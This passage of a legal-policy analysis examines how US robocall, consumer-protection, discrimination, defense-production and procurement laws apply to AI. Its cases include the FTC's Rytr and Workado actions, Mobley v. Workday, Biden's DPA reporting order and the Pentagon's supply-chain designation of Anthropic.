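In 2024 the FCC also tried to regulate AI in political advertising on television and radio. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) described the plan alongside the proposed fine for Kramer. In July the FCC voted 3–2 to seek public comment on the plan. Stations would have had to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose this on the air and in their public files. The plan covered ads about candidates and issues, and it did not prohibit any content.

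The FCC had less statutory support for an AI label on broadcast ads than it had for its robocall ruling, since no statute on broadcasting mentions artificial voices or images. Rosenworcel presented the label as an extension of disclosure rules the agency had applied to broadcasters for decades. But those rules mostly concern who paid for an ad, while an AI label tells viewers that an ad contains AI-generated content.

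Cooksey, the FEC's chairman, objected that the plan intruded on his agency's jurisdiction. The objection had some basis, since FECA gives the FEC exclusive civil enforcement of the statute's rules, including those on disclaimers in federal campaign ads. It is weaker for AI labels, which FECA does not require. Cooksey also believed that the FEC had no authority to regulate AI in ads. Both positions can be correct, because Congress may not have given either agency the authority to require AI labels on federal campaign ads.

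When Rosenworcel described the plan that September, she mentioned "local, state, and issue campaigns" but not federal candidates. A rule limited to those campaigns would have avoided most of the conflict with the FEC. It would also have excluded ads like the DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump, which she had cited as an example of the problem. Even the broader version would not have covered those pictures, because the campaign had posted them online.

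The proposal was still pending that autumn, according to Perkins Coie. The FCC had not adopted it by January 2025, when Rosenworcel left the agency and Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became chairman.

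## How far do consumer protection and discrimination laws reach AI?

The robocall law covers AI voices because Congress happened to use the word "artificial", but consumer protection and discrimination laws apply whatever tool a company uses. They forbid deceiving buyers, harming them unfairly, or denying people jobs or credit because of traits such as race or sex, so few people dispute that they cover AI. The harder disputes are over who is responsible when one company makes a tool and another uses it, and how far federal agencies are still willing to go in enforcing the laws.

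### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. Congress added those words in 1938 and left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts to work out what they cover.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive. The FEC has a heavier burden under Section 30124, which covers only fraudulent misrepresentation.

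Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising that its software could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, when its accuracy in tests on general text was 53 percent. The advertised figure met the test for deception because it was a claim, a reasonable buyer would believe it, and it was material, since people buy a detector for its accuracy. The FTC could also have called the practice unfair, because buyers lost money, most of them could not run their own tests, and the false number benefited only the seller. Deception was simpler to prove because it does not require weighing harm against benefits.

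Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a deceived buyer can't sue under it, although most states have similar laws that allow private suits. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It orders the company to stop and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

### Lies about AI products

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency accused the companies of using AI to "supercharge deceptive or unfair conduct". Three of the cases involved business opportunity schemes, which are much older than AI. Sellers in these schemes promise buyers an easy income, and in these three cases they promised that AI would help produce it.

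In the fourth case, DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it advertised as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers, and the order became final in January 2025. An ordinary reading of the FTC's statute covered the case because DoNotPay had made a claim about its own product without evidence, which would have been just as deceptive if the product had been a book of legal forms.

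The FTC kept bringing such cases after President Trump took office. In August 2025, four months after the Workado complaint, it sued Air AI, which sold conversational software to small businesses, over the company's promises about earnings and refunds.

In 2026, the FTC turned to AI agents, software that acts on a company's behalf with little supervision. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* in October that the FTC considers companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do. This is a modest reading of Section 5 of the FTC Act, because a business that lets software negotiate with its customers has chosen to deal with them that way, and no third party's decision intervenes between that choice and the harm.

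### The Rytr case

The fifth case in Operation AI Comply was different because the FTC accused Rytr of supplying a tool for fake reviews, not of lying to anyone itself. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature called "Testimonial & Review". The FTC alleged that this feature produced reviews with specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The agency, then chaired by Lina Khan, concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, according to Broadband Breakfast. Rytr settled and accepted an order that barred it from offering such a service.

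The idea of punishing a supplier dates back at least to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). A manufacturer sold mostly cotton underwear in boxes labelled as wool. Shopkeepers generally knew the truth, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was at fault for supplying the means of deceiving those customers.

Like that manufacturer, Rytr produced the false details itself, through its software. But the manufacturer's label was false on every box, while a draft review becomes a lie only when someone posts it without having had the experience it describes. A real customer could use the same feature to draft an honest review and correct the details. The strength of the case therefore depended on how many subscribers did that, and the claim about the feature's "likely only use" was an inference.

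Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also argued that penalizing the developer of a multipurpose tool because others might use it to deceive people would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it did so on the grounds that the facts alleged in the complaint did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. It was the FTC's first action under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House had told the agency to review its past orders. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding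 Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to "condemning a technology or service" merely because someone might misuse it.

That objection is fair as a general principle, but it understates the original case. Khan's FTC had challenged one feature, not the rest of Rytr's product or AI writing tools in general, and alleged that some people used it on a scale that no honest reviewer would need. The complaint's evidence of injury was weaker. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* takes the reversal to mean that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a product with both lawful and unlawful uses unfair.

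No court ruled on either view because Rytr settled. A later FTC could revive the theory, and its case would be stronger with evidence that subscribers posted the reviews and that buyers relied on them.

The same question arises for software that clones voices. The software behind the fake Biden call has many lawful uses, and selling it deceives nobody. Under the FTC's current approach, a seller faces little risk of enforcement merely because some customers commit fraud. The agency would have a better case if the seller advertised the software for scams or kept serving a customer it knew to be a fraudster. In February 2024, the FTC proposed a rule that would have barred companies from supplying a product when they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use it for unlawful impersonation. The agency had not adopted the rule when Khan stepped down.

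### Why campaigns mostly fall outside Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act protects people as consumers, but a fake clip of a candidate may change a vote without affecting a purchase. Campaign committees also don't operate for profit, and the Act's definition of a corporation excludes most nonprofits.

The First Amendment is also an obstacle, because courts let the government police misleading product advertisements much more freely than misleading political argument. An official can check a claim that a product is "98 percent accurate" against test results. If the FTC checked claims about candidates, commissioners appointed by a president would be judging what that president's opponents say.

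A business that used an AI clone of a candidate to sell commemorative coins would be deceiving buyers, so Section 5 would apply. The Take It Down Act of 2025 also gives the FTC a role in getting intimate deepfakes removed from websites, but it does not cover campaign lies.

### An attempt to displace state AI laws

The most disputed use of Section 5 in 2026 was a proposed policy statement on AI. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models (Federal Register, 2025). The statement had to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

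Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also told the attorney general to create a task force to sue over state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous laws and make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

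The 90 days ran out in March 2026. On July 1 the FTC published a proposal and asked for comments by the end of the month. The commission voted 2–0 (FTC, 2026), with far fewer votes than the FEC needs to act.

The FTC reasoned that AI companies sell their systems as tools meant to give accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly designs a system to pursue another goal may be deceiving its users. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the goal could be ideological or could just be to avoid liability under a state law. Hallucinations, which are unintended errors caused by the technology's limits, generally do not raise the same concern. A company can reduce its risk with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect, but not with a line in its terms of service.

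Ordinary Section 5 law covers some deception by AI. A company that advertises an impartial AI travel assistant but secretly programs it to recommend hotels that pay a commission deceives its customers, just as it would if a human travel agent made the recommendations. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepted that the FTC was addressing a genuine concern and that several elements of its proposal rested on established principles, but found that others departed from them.

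The argument works less well for the state laws that prompted the order. A program that scores job applicants makes predictions, which aren't "truthful" in the way that the answer to a question about a date can be. If the program was trained on years of decisions by managers who undervalued women, correcting its scores might make them more accurate, so a law against discriminatory results does not necessarily require anyone to falsify the program's output.

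The preemption argument is even weaker. The FTC wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts usually find such a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. But under the FTC's own proposal, a developer could obey both by adjusting its model as the state requires and telling users prominently that it has done so. It is hard to see a conflict unless a state forbids that disclosure.

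The International Center for Law & Economics suggested that the FTC might have meant only that obeying a state law is no defense to a charge of deception. The center thought this could be useful guidance if the FTC explained it clearly, but said that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, also found the no-defense argument in the proposal. If that is the FTC's only argument, states can keep enforcing their laws, whereas preemption would stop them.

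Other critics objected to the use of a policy statement. Before the proposal appeared, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a policy statement is nonbinding and could not preempt any more state law than existing law already does. An FTC regulation might, and a federal appeals court once upheld one that displaced state law only where the two directly conflicted. But the association estimated that such a regulation would take about seven years.

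TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, pointed out that the FTC has long encouraged states to pass their own laws against deception. It also quoted Ferguson's own earlier criticism of agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". TechFreedom worried that a state might drop a law to avoid a fight even if the statement had no legal force. Jung (2026) argued against broad preemption in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that February, months before the agency released its text.

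Privacy and civil liberties groups objected to the substance of the FTC's proposal. EPIC (2026) argued that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with a law meant to protect consumers. The ACLU (2026) raised First Amendment concerns, since some uses of AI models involve speech or editorial choices. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected to the government making itself the arbiter of truth. This last objection is strongest where the proposal concerns ideology. Officials can establish fairly easily whether a travel assistant takes commissions, but to decide that an answer about immigration has been steered away from accuracy, they must also decide what the accurate answer was.

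Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the center of the dispute. The state had enacted a replacement in May, and Inside Privacy cites a section of it when describing the FTC's worry that AI companies could be liable for discrimination by their customers.

No final version of the statement is publicly known. The draft also contained little about actual conduct. BCLP (2026), another law firm, found the draft's examples mostly hypothetical, apart from one FTC case over claims about a conversational AI tool. Section 5 already covered false sales claims of that kind.

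### Neutral rules with unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and later statutes cover age and disability. An employer breaks Title VII by rejecting someone for being a woman. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can also break it without intending to discriminate, if a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

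The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company had not shown that they had much to do with the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company that screens résumés with software. The software has no data on applicants' sex, but it marks down people who have spent more than a year out of work. More of the women have done so, often to look after children. The software passes 60 men and 36 women.

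The women's pass rate is 60 percent of the men's (36 ÷ 60 = 0.6). Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of adverse impact, so at least 48 women would have had to pass to reach that threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the gap is about 3.4 standard deviations from what equal pass rates would produce, and courts often consider two or three significant.

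The employer can still defend the software by proving that marking down long gaps is job-related and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because people with recent experience perform better. Even then, the women can win if they identify another method, such as a short work test, that would serve the employer as well with less effect on women, and the employer refuses to adopt it.

This approach suits AI because it doesn't require anyone to find a motive in a computer program. However, it needs data on many applicants. If only 10 men and 10 women had applied, and 6 men and 4 women had passed, the women's pass rate would be 67 percent of the men's, but luck could easily explain the gap. A single rejected applicant has even less data, and usually cannot tell whether software played any part.

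### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading test of these laws against AI, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, in 2023. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, suggesting that no person had read the application.

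Mobley sued Workday, the software company, rather than the employers that had turned him down. The discrimination statutes mainly regulate employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

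Lin's reading resolves the difficulty in Rytr by giving a reason to hold the supplier of a tool responsible. Rytr's subscribers decided what to post, whereas Workday's software, if Mobley is right, made part of the hiring decision itself. A company that sold employers a spreadsheet would not become their agent just because they used it to sort applicants.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, so that other applicants aged 40 or over could learn of the suit and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. At a hearing that month on whether California's civil rights laws apply to Workday, which is based in the state, she called the company's position "odd". Law360's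 *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports her concern that this position would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries.

The plaintiffs then asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on November 10, 2026, and moved to break up the age collective as well. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and wrote that the classes would include millions of people who had applied to hundreds of employers over six years.

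Workday mainly argues that the plaintiffs are not challenging a single practice. They challenge three features: one that compares a résumé with a job posting, one that measures how well an application matches the job, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age-discrimination collective.

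If customers' settings change the results, an average across hundreds of employers might hide which employers screened fairly and which did not. But if the same model scored applicants much the same way everywhere, the settings matter less, and a large group is the best way to detect a pattern. Breaking up the collective would leave its members to sue one by one, and few of them would have enough data to prove disparate impact. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the hearing on Workday's motion is set for March 9, 2027.

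No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The age claims also face a legal risk because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law's disparate impact provision protects employees but not applicants. Those rulings do not bind Lin, but they could matter if the case reaches the Supreme Court.

### Federal retreat from disparate impact

Early in Mobley's case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting his theory that Workday could be liable. It had also published guidance in 2023 on how Title VII applies to hiring software. In January 2025, the agency removed its AI guidance from its website.

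In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to the National Consumer Law Center, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

None of this changed Title VII, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. A worker whose complaint the EEOC closes can still sue, but loses an investigator who can demand the employer's records, which usually contain the pass rates. This loss matters most in small cases, where no law firm expects to earn enough to pay for the work of getting those records. Mobley had lawyers and a defendant with thousands of customers, so his case continued without federal help.

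In January 2026, two job seekers also sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, which would give applicants a right to see them and dispute mistakes. The claim doesn't require proof of discrimination, but a court would have to accept that a score made for a hiring manager is the kind of report Congress had in mind when it regulated credit bureaus and background checks.

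States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Blaming the software was already a poor defense to disparate impact claims, which do not depend on the employer's intent. The law may be more useful against an employer that denies intentional discrimination by saying it only followed a score.

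### When an algorithm refuses credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them, a duty that employers generally do not have. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. It must identify the main factors that actually counted against the applicant, such as a short time in a job or a high level of debt.

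Identifying the specific reasons for a credit decision is simple when a lender uses a scorecard that adds up points. It is harder with a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of variables, because the effect of one variable may depend on several others. The lender can estimate which factors lowered the score most, but different methods may rank them differently. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, published its view that a lender that cannot identify its specific reasons cannot lawfully use the model for credit decisions, however complex the model is.

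A year later the bureau added that lenders may not simply tick the closest item on its sample form. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason. The 1974 Act imposes the duty to give reasons, so the duty would remain even if officials withdrew this guidance.

A notice helps an applicant correct an error or improve a later application, but it does not show whether the reason was fair. An accurate notice might give "length of employment" as the reason for a refusal without revealing that the model rejects women more often than men with similar repayment records. Finding that out requires comparing results across many applicants, which again requires a theory of disparate impact.

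In April 2026, the CFPB rejected that theory for credit by publishing a rule that removed the "effects test", the older name for disparate impact, from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21. Its other two major changes narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerned the duty to give reasons.

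Disparate impact liability was easier to reject under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act than it would have been under employment law, because Congress never expressly wrote it into the credit statute. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that those words do not refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026). The age discrimination law, by contrast, refers to practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Supreme Court relied on such wording when it allowed disparate impact claims under that law.

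Under *Loper Bright*, the older reading should carry more weight than the new one because it is early and consistent. NCLC notes that Regulation B had included the effects test since 1977, three years after the Act passed, citing what Congress intended. The text had stayed largely the same since then. But a judge who thinks the Act's words are clear would not need to consider either reading. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

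Borrowers can still sue lenders under the 1974 Act, and courts would interpret the statute for themselves. But the Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official CFPB regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nothing for a model it used while the 2026 rule was in force. The bureau's change may thus weaken private suits as well as its own enforcement, whereas the EEOC's withdrawal of guidance did not weaken private suits.

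Lenders must still pay attention to unequal results. KPMG notes that the CFPB's new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) leaves in place state laws on disparate impact and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* listed California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules, and predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue the CFPB.

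In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over an AI underwriting model. The state alleged that the model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that some of the company's denial notices gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for unfair results.

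## Can older security laws reach the development of powerful AI models?

Robocall, consumer protection and discrimination laws apply once someone uses AI on voters, customers or job applicants. They give agencies little authority over a company that is still building a model, even one that might help its users make a weapon. Among older statutes, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has come closest to filling this gap. In 2023 the federal government used it to make AI companies report what they were building and how they tested it, but the Act gave officials no clear power to make the companies build it safely.

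### A power to ask questions

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) soon after the Korean War began, so that the military could get what it needed from private industry. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Act's three main parts. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials. Title III offers companies money to expand production. Title VII includes a power to gather information.

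Under Title VII, the president can require reports and records from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these studies as surveys. Companies must answer, and willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

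Most surveys attract little attention. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department would survey about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The survey would ask about the costs and delays that keep the technology out of military supply chains.

### Reports on the largest training runs

President Joe Biden applied this power to AI in October 2023. Section 4.2 of his *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from theft, and who held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something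 dangerous.

Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, though real training runs are slower because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

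A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so the government could learn about a model before anyone knew what the model could do. But the threshold was crude because it was based on computing rather than capability, and it could miss a dangerous model or include a harmless one.

In January 2024, Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) that companies would soon start submitting their test results. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making the reports an ongoing requirement. Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing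 Clusters*.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. He did not change the Act, so a later president could use it to ask similar questions.

### Did the Act allow it?

The government has a good argument from the text of Title VII, which covers any person, not just military contractors, and mentions both reports and regulations. Its reference to the president's discretion also matters after *Loper Bright*, because courts still respect discretion that Congress has expressly delegated. The armed forces use AI, so the government can reasonably treat whether American companies can build the best models and keep foreign spies from stealing them as a defense question. The duty also did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

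Critics thought Biden's order stretched a law about wartime supply. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, called the Act a Cold War–era law and pointed out that the order came from much broader worries, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. Ordinary surveys cover what an industry can produce for the country's defense, but the order required companies to keep officials informed about products meant mostly for the public, and red-team results resemble what a regulator would want to see before approving a product. If a court saw this duty as the start of a licensing system, it might apply the major questions doctrine. Morrison Foerster also raised constitutional questions about compelled disclosure.

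Only one section of Biden's order relied on the Act's information power, so the order's breadth is weaker evidence than the critics suggest. The questions about stolen weights and computing clusters fit a survey of the defense industry well. Test results also fit when the test is whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The government's position would have been much harder to defend if officials had used the answers to decide which models a company could release, because Title VII does not mention approval. No court ruling on the reporting duty is publicly known, and little was left to challenge once Trump revoked the order.

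### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In 2026 the government threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose. The Defense Department had been using the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

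LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But LawAI added that whether a Title I order is legal depends on what it requires.

An order that put the department ahead of other customers for an existing version of Claude would be close to what Title I normally does. An order to retrain Claude to do tasks it had learned to refuse would be much harder to justify, because it would require a new product. The department's demand fell between these. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept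 the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the government could have replied that the regulations let the department override such a rejection.

No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth carried out the other threat instead. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He issued the formal designations in early March under two procurement statutes.

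### Two statutes and two rulings

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 defense bill. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage "or otherwise subvert" them. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code.

Judge Rita Lin blocked this designation in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She held that the statute targets covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process.

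She thought the department's own conduct undermined its reasons. The risk memo came one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and its author, Emil Michael, was the official negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here". The threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. That last point is less damaging than it looks, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a military has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier that it depends on.

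The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Its definition covers "any person", not just an adversary, and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or function. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

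The different wording helps explain the different results, but the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the department. Lin saw no basis for suspecting sabotage, even with the greatest possible deference to the government. The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage military purchases of AI during a war. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act "or the Constitution". That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that he had retaliated against the company for its speech.

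Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do. It is less obviously a reason to stop other defense contractors from using Claude in military work, although a contractor's system could expose the department to the same uncertainty.

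The D.C. Circuit's reading is hard to limit because every AI developer designs its models to refuse some requests. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

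As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. Until it does, the September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's decision concerned the other designation and the broader bans. The government had appealed her March injunction, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief, and Axios expected it to appeal the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

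### Information, supplies and safety standards

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The government could use Title VII to demand the test results, Title I to demand early access to the model for its own defense work, and procurement law to decline to buy the model. None of these powers clearly lets an agency order the company to fix the model before selling it to everyone else.

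A safety standard has to set an acceptable level of risk, a way of measuring it, and a consequence for failing. The Defense Production Act contains none of these for AI, and California and New York have passed new laws on the developers of the largest models instead of relying on old ones. Reports can still alert officials to a danger, so that they can warn the company, prepare defenses or ask Congress to act. But a duty to report test results may also discourage a company from running tests that could produce unwelcome results, unless the law also requires specific tests.

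Another limit, exposed by the Anthropic dispute, is that the government can use its power over supplies to seek whatever it wants from a product. In 2026 it wanted fewer restrictions. A later administration could instead use its purchasing power to favor testing, by buying only models that had passed certain tests, but a developer could avoid the tests by giving up government business.

Presidents have used the Act for many other purposes. In June 2026, Trump used it to rebuild weapons stockpiles drained by the war with Iran, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump taps defence act to boost US weapons stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026). Grabow (2026) complained in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties had turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress extends them. The latest extension ends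 in September 2026, according to LawAI's writing on Hegseth's threat, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a proposal to revise the Act.

Export-control law can apply to the model itself. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the department issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, again using a threshold of 10^26 operations. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have controlled where a company could send a model's weights, but not how the company trained or tested the model if it kept the weights in the United States.

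## What do state deepfake laws add?

About thirty states have written laws on election deepfakes, compared with two that have written laws for developers of the largest AI models. Many of the deepfake laws apply to people whom Section 30124(a) leaves out, including super PACs and private citizens. They can also cover a fake clip even if its sponsor is honest about having paid for it. In most of these states, however, the clip can stay in circulation if it carries an AI label.

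### Thirty-one states, counted two ways

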